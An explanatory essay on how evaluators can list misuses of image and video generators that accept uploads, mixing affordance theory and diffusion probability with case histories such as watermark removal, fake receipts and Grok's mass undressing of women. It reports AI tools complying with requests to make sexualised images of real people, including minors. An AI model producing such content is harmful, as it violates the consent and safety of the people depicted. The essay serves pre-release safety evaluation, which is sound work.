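# Listing the Misuses That Open-Ended Inputs Make Possible in Generative Models, Before Release

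## What open-ended inputs are and what has to be listed

A generative model is a computer program trained on a very large number of existing images, videos, sounds or texts to produce new ones. Users steer it with a written prompt, a photo, a video clip, a recording, or a mask (an outline that marks the part of a picture to change). Anything that goes into the model and shapes its output is a *conditioning input*. Each place where a product accepts one, such as an upload field or a slot for a reference clip, is an *input channel*.

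An input is open-ended if, before release, the maker cannot look at everything users might enter. The maker can look at every option in a menu of twelve art styles, but not at every picture a user might put in an upload field, such as a holiday snap, a scanned passport or a photo of an ex-wife. Products with open-ended inputs therefore have uses that nobody at the company thought of, and some of those uses hurt people. Evaluators, the people inside or outside a company who check a model before release, try to list the harmful uses. To do that, they have to settle what counts as a use and which facts about it to write down.

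### What changes when a generator accepts uploads

The simplest image generators take only text. Google's *How AI makes virtual try-on more realistic* describes the usual method, diffusion, as gradually adding noise to an image until it is unrecognisable, then removing the noise until the image comes back. A model that has learned to remove noise can start from pure noise and produce a new image, guided by the user's text.

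A text-only image generator can draw only on the user's words and its training. Asked for a woman in a red coat, it produces nobody in particular. It may produce a recognisable film star if the training data held enough photos of her, but not the user's neighbour, because no description in words pins down her face well enough. An upload field removes that obstacle, because the user can supply a photo of the neighbour. The same goes for a signed contract or a photographer's watermarked picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into that model, mentions the ability to take in images and transform them when comparing the generator with the earlier DALL·E 3 series, and says the new capabilities bring some new risks.

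Changing somebody's outfit is an ordinary example. Google built a shopping tool that does this. The diffusion model Google describes takes two images as conditioning inputs, one of a garment and one of a person, and no text. It outputs a realistic picture of the person wearing the garment. Google trained it on pairs of images showing a person wearing a garment in two different poses, then repeated the process with millions of random pairs of garments and people. Nothing in the inputs or training Google describes depends on who the person is or whether they object.

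In the first version of Google's virtual try-on tool, shoppers chose from a set of real models with different body shapes. Google later added an upload field, and *Shop with AI Mode* invited people to try on billions of listings "just by uploading a photo". This helps shoppers who upload photos of themselves. But someone could abuse the same function by copying a colleague's photo from her social media page and generating an image of her in a garment she would never wear in front of that person.

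To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to record the subject and the authorisation as well as the operation. The *operation* is what the software does to the input. It may remove, replace, restore, extend or transfer something, or convert it to another medium. For both the shopper and the colleague, the operation is replacing clothes. The *subject* is who or what the input shows or contains, such as an identifiable adult, a child, an identity document or a protected work. *Authorisation* is whether the user has the right or the consent to perform the operation on that subject.

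The "this" in that definition matters. People own their passports, in the everyday sense, but have no right to change the date of birth, and a satirist may be free to put a head of state in a clown suit without asking. Whose photo it is therefore gives only a decent first approximation to authorisation. The problem is hard for a developer because an ordinary photo file contains no record of authorisation, so the shopper's picture and the colleague's picture can be identical in everything a model receives as input.

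### Affordances, hidden and otherwise

An *affordance* is what a thing lets somebody do. The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". He coined the noun because he wanted a term that referred to both the animal and its surroundings. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other.

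Two more of Gibson's points apply to software. First, one object has many affordances. A stone that can serve as a missile can also be a paperweight, a bookend or a hammer, and calling it a paperweight does not stop anyone from throwing it. Second, an object's affordances do not change when people's needs do. Earlier psychologists had held that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that it always affords posting letters, whether or not people pay attention to this.

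Donald Norman, in *Affordances and Design*, describes how the meaning of "affordance" then changed. He introduced the word to design in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, and designers came to use it for the actions that a product visibly suggests. Norman accepts part of the blame and says he should have written "perceived affordance", because designers care much more about what users think they can do than about what they can actually do. That priority makes sense for laying out buttons, but it is nearly useless for finding misuses, since harmful uses are often ones that no button suggests. Norman also recognizes the original sense of the word, and suspects that nobody knows all the affordances of even everyday objects.

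Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, introduced terms for the gap between the two senses. An affordance is perceptible when people have information that it exists and hidden when they have none. For example, a pit affords falling even if brush covers it. An affordance is false when the information suggests an action that isn't possible. For an evaluator, the advertised outfit change is perceptible, an unadvertised use of the same upload field is hidden, and a use that sounds plausible but that the model cannot perform is false. Gaver also described affordances that people discover in sequence, as when gripping a door handle reveals that it turns. Users learn what generators can do in much the same way, by trying one thing and noticing what else happened.

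AI auditors have borrowed the term "affordances" and treat the AI system itself as the actor. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it, such as an internet connection. The paper uses this definition to distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now with the affordances it has. A system with the skill to browse the web but no connection has the absolute capability but lacks the contextual one. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it can obtain from its present position. For instance,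 a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may still reach the answer if it can browse the web and find a calculator there.

Sharkey and colleagues list what turns an absolute capability into one that the system can exercise: how widely the developer distributes the system, which interfaces and tools surround it, whether it trains on live interactions, and which guardrails constrain it. A change to any of these can make a system more dangerous even if the model stays the same, so they want auditors to examine every proposed change. They were concerned with catastrophic risks and expressly left smaller harms aside, but the distinction doesn't depend on the size of the harm. Letting shoppers upload a picture, where before they chose a model from a menu, is also a change of affordances.

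When listing misuses, it makes sense to treat the human as the actor again, as in Gibson, and to keep the auditors' point about access and tools. An affordance is then something a given user can do with a given system, and it depends on the model, the interface and the user's access. A *misuse affordance* is one that lets a user harm someone or break the law, whether or not the maker intended it.

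### Model, product, advertisement, safeguard

Discussions of a new release tend not to distinguish between what the model can do, what the product lets a user do, what the maker advertises and what the safeguards stop. Google's try-on tool is a good example of how these differ, because reporters looked at it in its first days.

The product was advertised as a way to try clothes on oneself. The technology news site Information Age (2025) reported that the test version told users to upload only photos of themselves, but nothing technically prevented them from using photos of others. The reviewer Marques Brownlee, who got a picture of himself in a dress, pointed out the same gap. Another user generated a picture of themselves in a T-shirt with a sexual slogan, which suggests that a garment can pass a filter on clothing categories and still embarrass the person wearing it.

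Google did have safeguards. A spokesperson told Information Age that the tool blocked sensitive categories such as swimwear and lingerie, along with photos of clearly identifiable minors, and added that it "won't always get it right". A *safeguard* is a measure that stops or limits a use by refusing a request, filtering inputs or outputs, or removing an input channel. The instruction to upload only one's own photo was not a safeguard in this sense, because it constrained only people who were inclined to follow it. Google's help page for the tool now allows a photo of someone else if the user has permission, and makes the user solely responsible for having that permission.

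The underlying model's capabilities are the hardest of the four to see from outside. A block on lingerie would be pointless if the model could not render lingerie, so presumably Google thought it could, or might. But the help page lists lingerie, bathing suits and accessories together as items that "aren't supported", and accessories were probably not left out for safety. An outsider can't tell a safeguard from a feature that nobody has built yet. The difference matters at the next update, when a team may add the missing feature without knowing that its absence was preventing a misuse.

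A list of features is therefore not enough as a list of misuses. A feature such as "change the outfit" specifies an input and an operation, but not the subject or whether the use is authorised. Depending on those two things, the same feature has many uses, some harmless and some criminal. These misuses are the easier ones to list, because the evaluator can start from the feature. The model may also perform operations that are on no feature list because nobody set out to build them, and a review based on the product menu will miss them all.

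### A hypothetical video generator

The try-on tool is narrow because it takes in two images and produces one. Newer products are much broader, and an invented example helps in reasoning about them.

Suppose a company is about to release a video generator with four input channels, one each for text, images, video clips and audio recordings. Users can fill any or all of them, and the model returns a short clip with sound. The company advertises it for making product adverts and music videos and for tidying up home footage. The public will use it through an app, and other businesses will send requests to the same model from their own software through a developer interface.

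Models with open-ended inputs already exist. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) announced a video model that takes text, images, audio and video, and that can edit as well as generate. According to Cloudflare's developer page, *Seedance 2.0*, a request can include up to nine images, three videos and three audio files as references. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* carries the slogan "Create anything from anything", starting with video, which would be a daunting range for an evaluator to cover.

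The hypothetical company does not advertise an outfit tool. But its product takes a photo and a sentence of text, so it may well be able to change somebody's clothes, and nobody will know until someone tries. If the input is a video clip instead, the person in the new clothes moves, and if a recording of their voice is added, they may speak. A still picture of a colleague in an outfit she never wore is humiliating, and a video of her talking in it is also, to most viewers, evidence that she wore it.

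### What each entry has to contain

An evaluator of this product starts from a *grid*, a table of all combinations of input types, operations, subjects and authorisations. Each combination that nobody has tested yet is a *candidate use*. A *probe* is a small, repeatable test of whether one candidate use works. If testing shows that the model or the product can perform it, the candidate becomes a *confirmed use*.

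A finished entry has seven parts. Input, operation, subject and authorisation identify the use. The likely harm says why anyone should care about it. The test result and the safeguard record what the evaluator found and what stands in the way. Here are four entries for outfit changes on the hypothetical generator, with invented results:

| Input | Operation | Subject | Authorisation | Likely harm | Test result | Safeguard |
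|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | Replace clothing | Identifiable adult | User's own photo | None expected | Works | None needed |
| Photo | Replace clothing | Identifiable adult | No consent | Sexualised or humiliating image of a real person | App refuses; works through the developer interface | Filter in the app only |
| Photo | Replace clothing | Child | A parent's permission | Sexualised image of a child | Upload refused everywhere | Filter on uploads |
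| Clip and voice recording | Replace clothing, transfer voice | Identifiable adult | No consent | False footage that viewers take for real | Fails: the face is unrecognisable | None |

The top two rows share an input, an operation and a type of subject, so a feature list would show them as one line. Whether the model can do what the second row describes also depends on how the user accesses it. In the child's row, a parent's permission makes no difference to the decision. Google likewise tells users of its try-on tool not to upload photos of children, with no exception for parents.

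The talking video in the last row is the use most likely to cause trouble later. It fails because this version of the model is not good enough, and nothing is in place to stop it once the model improves. The child's photo in the row above fails because a filter stops it. A report that recorded only test results would make the two look equally safe.

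## Why one input channel supports many operations

A generative model can perform operations that nobody set out to build because it is trained to fit whole pictures (or clips, or recordings), not a list of tasks. A model that fits whole pictures well can often also fill in, sharpen, recolour or alter a picture that somebody supplies. The argument for this is a short piece of probability theory that can be shown with a two-pixel image.

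### A two-pixel image

Suppose every picture has a left pixel and a right pixel, and each pixel is either dark (A) or light (B). The four possible pictures are AA, AB, BA and BB, and they make up 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the training data. A perfectly trained generator reproduces these frequencies, so it outputs AA 40% of the time. The list of four probabilities is called a *joint distribution* because it covers both pixels together.

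Now a user uploads a picture with the right half torn off. The left pixel is B, so only BA and BB fit. Their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, and dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.4 for BA and 0.6 for BB. Picking one of the two with those probabilities fills in the missing half. If the left half is missing instead and the right pixel is B, then AB and BB fit, and the same division gives 0.25 and 0.75.

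| Picture (left, right) | Joint probability | Given left = B | Given right = B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| BA | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| BB | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are *conditional distributions*, the probabilities of the whole picture once part of it is fixed. The generator can fill in a right or left half without being trained to, because both distributions follow from the first column by division. Whichever part of the picture is given, the rest can be filled in the same way.

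In many edits, the user keeps part of a picture and the model samples the rest. A two-pixel picture allows only two ways to do this, but for a million-pixel picture the number of ways has about 300,000 digits. Nearly all of them are pointless, but one has the model replace only the pixels under a photographer's watermark, and another has it replace only somebody's clothes.

The argument also applies across media. A joint distribution over pictures and captions includes the distribution of pictures given a caption, which can be used to generate images, and the distribution of captions given a picture, which can be used to describe them. Similarly, a joint distribution over faces and voices includes the distribution of voices given a face, so a portrait can be enough to produce a voice. Users can fill the hypothetical video generator's four input channels in fifteen combinations, each of which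 calls for a different conditional distribution.

### From missing pixels to blurred ones

Often the user has a damaged version of the whole picture rather than an intact part of it. Engineers call the task of working back to the original an inverse problem. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) gives the standard set-up: y = A(x) + noise. Here x is the original picture, A is whatever happened to it (not to be confused with the dark pixel), and y is the measurement, meaning the version the user actually has. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible original:

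p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The *prior*, p(x), is how common the picture x is in general, which the generator has learned. The *likelihood*, p(y | x), is how probable the user's damaged version y would be if x were the original. Multiplying the two for every candidate x, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probability that each x is the original, given y.

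In the two-pixel world, the picture generator can also be used to sharpen a blurred picture. Suppose the blur averages the two pixels and the result is mid-grey. AA would have come out dark and BB light, so each has likelihood 0. AB and BA would both have come out mid-grey, so each has likelihood 1. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.1 for AB and 0.2 for BA, which rescale to one third and two thirds.

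Filling in a torn picture and sharpening a blurred one use the same prior, which takes all the expensive training. Only the likelihood changes, because it depends on A, the operation that degraded the image. If A deletes a region, the procedure fills the gap. If A blurs the image, the procedure sharpens it, and if A removes colour, the procedure colourises it, as with old photographs.

Real pictures are far too numerous to list, so a diffusion model works with something else, the *score*. For a noisy picture, the score is the direction in which to change every pixel so that the picture becomes more probable. The model follows the score, with some randomness, at each step of noise removal. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to the picture then gives

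∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The network supplies the first term on the right. The second pushes the emerging picture towards the user's version. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) used this sum to fill gaps in pictures and to colour greyscale ones. The same model did both tasks without retraining, though it had been trained only to generate pictures.

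The second term is hard to compute because A acts on the clean picture, and midway through generation the sampler has only a noisy one. *Frequency-Guided Posterior Sampling for Diffusion-Based Image Restoration* (2024) explains that training a separate conditional model would avoid this difficulty, but every new kind of damage would then need its own model. Practical methods instead estimate the clean picture at each step and compare that estimate with the measurement. According to *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026), these methods have performed well in practice, but many lack a guarantee that their outputs follow the true posterior.

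### Why a restored face is a guess

In the grey two-pixel case, a sharpening tool that always answers BA will be wrong one time in three, and its wrong answers will look as crisp as its right ones. More training can't fix this, because the blur destroyed the information about which side was dark, and the prior can only supply the usual arrangement.

*Image Deblending with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that several different originals can give identical measurements, and that starting the sampler from different noise produces different plausible answers. These differences matter a great deal for faces. *HDRFace* (2026), which presents a face restoration method, notes that when the input has lost the details that identify a person, the exact face remains ambiguous "even for a strong generative prior". Even when the overall identity survives, the method can invent the fringe, the corners of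 the eyes, the teeth or the earrings.

Errors are easy to check on licence plates because each digit is either right or wrong. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (2026) compared diffusion-based restoration with a non-generative method. On a plate reading 132086, seen at a steep angle, the diffusion model turned the leading 1 into a clear 9. The other method left a blur, which is much safer because a later check can reject it.

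The same thing happened in public in January 2026, after an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good. Eyewitness videos showed the agent wearing a mask, and users on X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to unmask him. NPR (2026) reported that Grok appeared to have produced the unmasked picture that then circulated. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries, told NPR that AI enhancement has "a tendency to hallucinate facial details". The fact-checking site PolitiFact described the result as an image of a completely different person.

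An evaluator should therefore define success carefully for an operation like unmasking. A convincing picture can cause harm even if the face is wrong, because people who believe it may go after whoever happens to resemble it. Unmasking doesn't recover the true face, so it would look harmless if that were the only test.

A second input can resolve the ambiguity, rightly or wrongly. Some restoration tools also accept a clear reference photo of the person. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) reports a test that deliberately used a photo of somebody else. The output mostly followed the damaged picture while the person in it was still roughly recognisable, but the reference photo dominated once the damage had made them almost unrecognisable. A user could therefore use such a tool to "restore" a blurred face from a security camera into a sharp picture of someone they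 chose.

### Adding noise and taking it away again

Solving an inverse problem requires somebody to write down what happened to the picture. That works for a blur, but there is no formula that turns a photograph of a bedroom into a child's painting of one. Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*, found a way to do without the formula. Their method adds some noise to the user's picture and then has the diffusion model remove it:

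x(t₀) = g + σ(t₀) · z

Here g is the guide, the picture the user supplies, and z is random noise. The number t₀, between 0 and 1, sets how far along the noising process to start, and σ(t₀) is the strength of the noise at that point. The model denoises x(t₀) in the ordinary way. The noise hides the brush marks and other fine detail but leaves the broad layout, so the model adds new, realistic detail to that layout.

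The user gets the guide back unchanged at t₀ = 0 and a random picture at t₀ = 1, where nothing of the guide remains. In between, more noise makes the result more realistic but less faithful to the guide. Meng and colleagues used this one procedure to turn rough coloured strokes into photographs, change parts of photographs that a user had painted over, and blend pasted pieces into a scene. Competing methods at the time needed either new training data for each editing task or a specially designed optimisation. In one comparison, human raters found SDEdit's version more realistic than a competing method's about 95% of the time.

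The original SDEdit had no text prompt. In a model that takes text, the prompt shapes the prior, so a user can partly noise a photograph and then denoise it under a new description. If the photo shows a woman in a red coat and the new description is of a woman in a yellow raincoat, the result may keep her pose and the street behind her while changing the coat. The same equation applies when the new description is sexual.

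### Editing by instruction

Without a mask, SDEdit adds noise to the whole picture, and a little too much noise turns the woman into somebody else. Newer products accept an instruction instead. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a user uploading a photo of a cat and asking for a detective hat and a monocle. In later requests, the user puts the same cat in a video game.

The announcement's description of the training also matches the two-pixel example. OpenAI trained its models on "the joint distribution of online images and text", so they learned how images relate to each other as well as to language. One sample picture in the announcement is of a whiteboard with the words "Suppose we directly model p(text, pixels, sound)", followed by a proposal to do so with one big autoregressive transformer. An autoregressive model produces a sequence piece by piece, with each piece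 conditional on all the earlier ones. If the uploaded photo and the instruction come first in the sequence, the edited photo is a continuation.

The whiteboard is weaker evidence than the sentence about training, because its text was part of the prompt for a demonstration picture, not a technical specification. But OpenAI evidently liked the idea, since nearly the same words appear on a blackboard in an image that VentureBeat's *OpenAI president shares first image generated by GPT-4o* described as the model's first public image.

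OpenAI also mentions "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run. Makers of editing products may well train on before-and-after pairs too, as Google did with garments. For a commercial product, "without extra training" therefore means only that the company has not trained the model separately for each edit a user can describe. The company may still have trained it to follow editing instructions in general.

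### What one video model did when asked

The best-known test of how far instructions alone can go is Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). "Zero-shot" means that the model receives no examples of the task and no training for it. The researchers gave the video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, then examined the resulting eight-second clip. They tried 62 tasks twelve times each, judging success themselves, and measured another seven more systematically. In all, they generated 18,384 videos, some with the older Veo 2 for comparison.

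These are some of the success rates over twelve attempts:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Removing blur | 1.0 |
| Filling in missing regions | 1.0 |
| Extending a picture beyond its edges | 1.0 |
| Brightening a dark picture | 0.92 |
| Showing an object from new angles | 0.92 |
| Changing a figure's pose | 0.83 |
| Increasing resolution | 0.75 |
| Turning a selfie into a professional headshot | 0.42 |
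| Colouring a greyscale picture | 0.08 |

Veo 3 is sold for making videos. Wiedemer and colleagues tried it on classic image-processing tasks and report that only noise removal resembles its explicit training. The training videos may still have included relevant examples, such as clips of photo restorations. The success rates are also rough because most tasks used a single starting picture, so a rate of 1.0 on one blurry photo does not guarantee success on another.

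Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt for the video model, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks, such as a Sudoku. They treated the two models as one black box. That is the right choice for finding misuses, because users get the whole service and do not care which part produced the result.

Colouring is the exception. Veo 3 managed it only once in twelve tries, although Song and colleagues had coloured pictures with a far smaller generator five years earlier. Asking for an operation in plain words is evidently a less reliable way to reach a conditional distribution than using the mathematics of inverse problems. Success also depends on how the request is worded. When the task was to mirror a random pattern of coloured squares, the success rate was 68% with the best of ten prompts and 4% with the worst. For this reason, Wiedemer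 and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what the model can do.

Veo 3 also could not produce proper depth maps, tie a knot in a rope, find a word in a grid of letters or solve a jigsaw. When editing photographs, it preserved texture and detail well but tended to move the camera or set people in motion without being asked. Specialised programs still beat it at tasks such as finding edges.

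The comparison with Veo 2 is the most worrying result for anyone keeping a list of misuses. On small mazes, with ten attempts allowed, Veo 2 succeeded 14% of the time and Veo 3 succeeded 78% of the time. Google released the two models about three months apart.

Others have since extended the tests. *VGI-Bench* (2026) names three follow-up benchmarks, TiVi-Bench, V-ReasonBench and MMGR, and adds its own tests of goal-directed everyday procedures. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) mentions research in which video generators outlined anatomical structures in CT scans. A feature list for a product that makes clips would probably not include that use.

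### Showing the model what to do

When an operation is hard to put into words, users can define it by example, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The idea became famous with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020. If a user gives such a model three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French for the fourth. The examples are part of the conditioning input, and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) do not change.

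Later researchers summarise GPT-3's results as mixed. Performance often jumped with the first example, which showed the model what form the answer should take, but on many tasks it remained well below that of models trained specifically for them. GPT-3 was still a general tool that any user could apply to a new task by typing a few lines.

Video models have now reached the same stage. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Outsiders cannot know which tasks a company's training data contained, so the team invented one that was very unlikely to be there. It scrambles the colours of a picture by a fixed rule:

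new red = 255 − old blue
new green = old green
new blue = (old red + 128) mod 256

Each value runs from 0 to 255, and "mod 256" means that values above 255 start again from 0. The prompt always described the rule in words, but with the description alone, Omni's output was about as far from the correct picture as the untouched original. The team then tried 32 ways of laying out the examples and the picture to be changed. One example reduced the error in 31 of them, and four examples reduced it further in 28. Showing only a finished result, without the picture it came from, helped nearly as much as showing both.

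Examples also helped with some real tasks, including colouring each surface in a scene by the direction it faces, which is on the list of Veo 3's failures. Much of the error in that task came from using the wrong colour code, which a single example can correct. The models still performed much worse than specialised programs, and additional examples sometimes made the results worse because the output mixed elements from several of them. Hochlehnert and colleagues do not expect examples to help with everything, since in-context learning is generally thought to work within what training covered rather than add entirely new abilities.

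In-context learning makes the evaluator's list harder to complete. A list based on verbs a user might type (remove, replace, sharpen) will miss operations that a user defines with a pair of pictures. If an upload field accepts several images, a user can submit both the image to edit and the pictures that define the edit.

### When a possible operation does not work

A particular misuse may still fail, because the two-pixel argument assumed a perfect joint distribution and real models only approximate one. Small errors in the joint distribution can become large errors in a conditional one. Suppose a slightly mistrained generator produces AA with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, and AB with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1. Its random pictures would look almost correct. But when a user sets the right-hand pixel to B, the probability of AB falls from 0.25 to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 0.14. These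 errors are worst for rare inputs, because the training data contains little that resembles them.

A developer can also remove material before training. If the developer deletes every AB picture, a right pixel of B always yields BB, and the user cannot get AB at all. Filtering is less effective with real photographs. Even if the training data has no pictures of a certain colleague in swimwear, it still includes swimwear, and the user can upload a photo of the colleague. These models are good at combining the two. Removing all swimwear from the training data would work better, but the model would then be unable to draw ordinary beach scenes.

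A product may give users no way to request an operation that the model can perform. Google's first try-on tool, for example, had no upload field. Seedance's developer interface rejected video clips with visible faces, so Hochlehnert and colleagues had to run their body-joint tracking test on clips with the faces blurred.

Deriving an operation from the joint distribution gives an evaluator a hypothesis to test. An operation such as removing a watermark, changing a pose or generating a face from a blurred image belongs on the list of candidate uses as soon as somebody can say what would stay fixed and what the model would fill in. The evaluator then needs to probe whether this model, through this interface, performs the operation well enough to hurt anyone.

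## Image and video releases and the uses found afterwards

Since 2022, companies have released image and video generators and then learned from outsiders, often within days, what else the products could do. Useful points of comparison between these episodes are what each product accepted as input, what the company advertised, who found the harmful use and how soon, how far it spread, and how the company responded. It also matters whether the company foresaw the use, because that shows whether it needed a more complete list of misuses or a better decision about a misuse it had already identified.

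### Stable Diffusion, 2022

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and let anyone download the weights. The accompanying code accepted a picture as well as a text prompt, and altered the picture using SDEdit's method of adding noise and then removing it. An inpainting version followed in October, which filled in whatever part of a picture the user masked. Illustrators used these functions to finish sketches and retouch photos, and other people used them to make fake nude images of women from their photos.

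In December 2017, years before Stability AI released its image model, Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping model. Stability AI had no way to recall its model once people were running it at home. In November 2022 it released a second version, trained on data from which it had filtered explicit pictures, but many users complained and kept the first. A company that gives away a model's weights has no upload field to close later, so it has to list possible misuses before the release.

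### Watermarks and receipts, 2025

In March 2025, Google opened up access to image generation in its experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Users could upload a picture and describe a change in ordinary words. Google advertised the feature as a way to illustrate stories and edit pictures in conversation. Within a week, people on X and Reddit were posting stock photos after using the model to remove the watermarks and fill in the picture behind them, though it is unknown how widely people used it for this. The technology news site TechCrunch reported that the model did not reliably remove some semi-transparent watermarks or those that covered most of a picture.

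Google replied that using its tools to infringe copyright broke its terms of service, and that it was monitoring the experimental release. The company must have known that software could remove watermarks, because its own researchers had published a method for removing them from stock photos in 2017, partly to help photo agencies design better ones. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with newer image models, but that alone does not prevent the misuse. Removing a watermark requires filling in the part of the image it covers, and newer models tend to do this better, so an evaluator would have to test each new model.

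OpenAI released GPT‑4o's image generator later the same month and advertised its legible text, which earlier generators had usually mangled. Within a week, the investor Deedy Das posted a convincing fake receipt from a real San Francisco steakhouse. Soon afterwards, Borys Musielak, an investor in Poland, posted a replica of his own passport that he had made with it in about five minutes.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the generator's images contained metadata identifying their origin, that the company acted against users who broke its policies, and that fake receipts could have honest uses, such as teaching financial literacy. OpenAI therefore left this use open on purpose and relied on enforcement afterwards as the safeguard. The metadata help only someone who has the original file and thinks to check it.

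In October 2025, the Financial Times reported figures from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. Fake AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents AppZen saw that September, compared with none the year before. AppZen profits from worry about fraud, and its figure covers all image generators, so OpenAI's share is unknown. OpenAI has since released newer image models that render text even better.

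### Grok before December 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, was involved in by far the largest of these episodes, which regulators and reporters have documented in unusual detail. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's privacy law, describes three ways to use Grok: through its own app and website, through a chatbot inside the social network X, and by tagging the @Grok account in an X thread, where it replies. Pictures made in the first two ways stay private unless the user shares a link, while @Grok posts its pictures in the thread, where every reader can see them.

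In March 2025, xAI let the @Grok account generate images from text. About a month later, the account could also edit images, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask for changes. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, soon noticed people using it to undress women. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported in early May that the account often replied under the woman's own post with a picture of her in underwear or a swimsuit. It rejected requests for full nudity. Newcombe, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, added that dozens of users seemed to be doing this and that it had apparently caught on first in Kenya.

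The use was public knowledge about a month after the input channel opened. According to the photography site Digital Camera World, Grok began declining similar requests after the report. In July, xAI switched to a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving a person's face in an edited picture. Most people want this when they tidy up a family portrait, but it also made a woman easier to recognise when a stranger edited her picture to undress her.

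In August, a group of organisations warned in a letter that xAI was close to unleashing a flood of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Tyler Johnston, director of The Midas Project, an AI watchdog that signed the letter, later told Reuters that xAI's tool had been "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures posted by other people. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then download it or post it on X. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) noted that users did not need permission from whoever had posted the photo. Some artists, worried about paintings rather than people, noticed the same missing authorisation check and announced that they would stop sharing their work on X.

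### The surge at New Year

X Corp. and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent. That day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, aged perhaps 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who owns both companies, posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

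In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

Publicity is a more likely cause of the jump than the new button, which many reports blamed. The button was available for most of the quieter nine days, and the Privacy Commissioner found that the trouble arose mainly through the @Grok account, which had been editing photos since the spring. In Gaver's terms, a hidden affordance had become perceptible. Musk's post showed it to a huge audience, and every public reply from @Grok showed it to a few more people. The button probably helped by reminding users that they could edit any photo they saw.

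Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports 102 public requests for Grok to put people in photographs into bikinis, all made during ten minutes at midday, US Eastern Time, on 2 January. Most of the targets were young women, but a few were men and one was a monkey. Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied in seven more cases, sometimes by stripping a woman to her underwear but going no further. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, which is one reason later counts relied on the images instead.

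Reuters also spoke to a musician in Rio de Janeiro who had posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve. When she saw users asking Grok to undress her, she assumed it would refuse. It complied, and when she protested on X, other users asked for more explicit versions.

### How many images, and of whom

Two groups estimated how much of this output was sexual. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. They used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to classify those as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. The journalists estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. If that share held for all 4.4 million images, the total would be 1.8 million.

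The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million sexualised images. The Center has long opposed Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X and lost in the trial court. Still, its method was simple, and its figure is of the same order as the newspaper's.

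Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from what each group counted. The Center included men and children as well as women, and its definition covered any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so a picture of an invented woman in swimwear would qualify. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photos, so it could not assess consent or distinguish edits of real photos from pictures made from text alone. Three million is an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number of people harmed could be much smaller.

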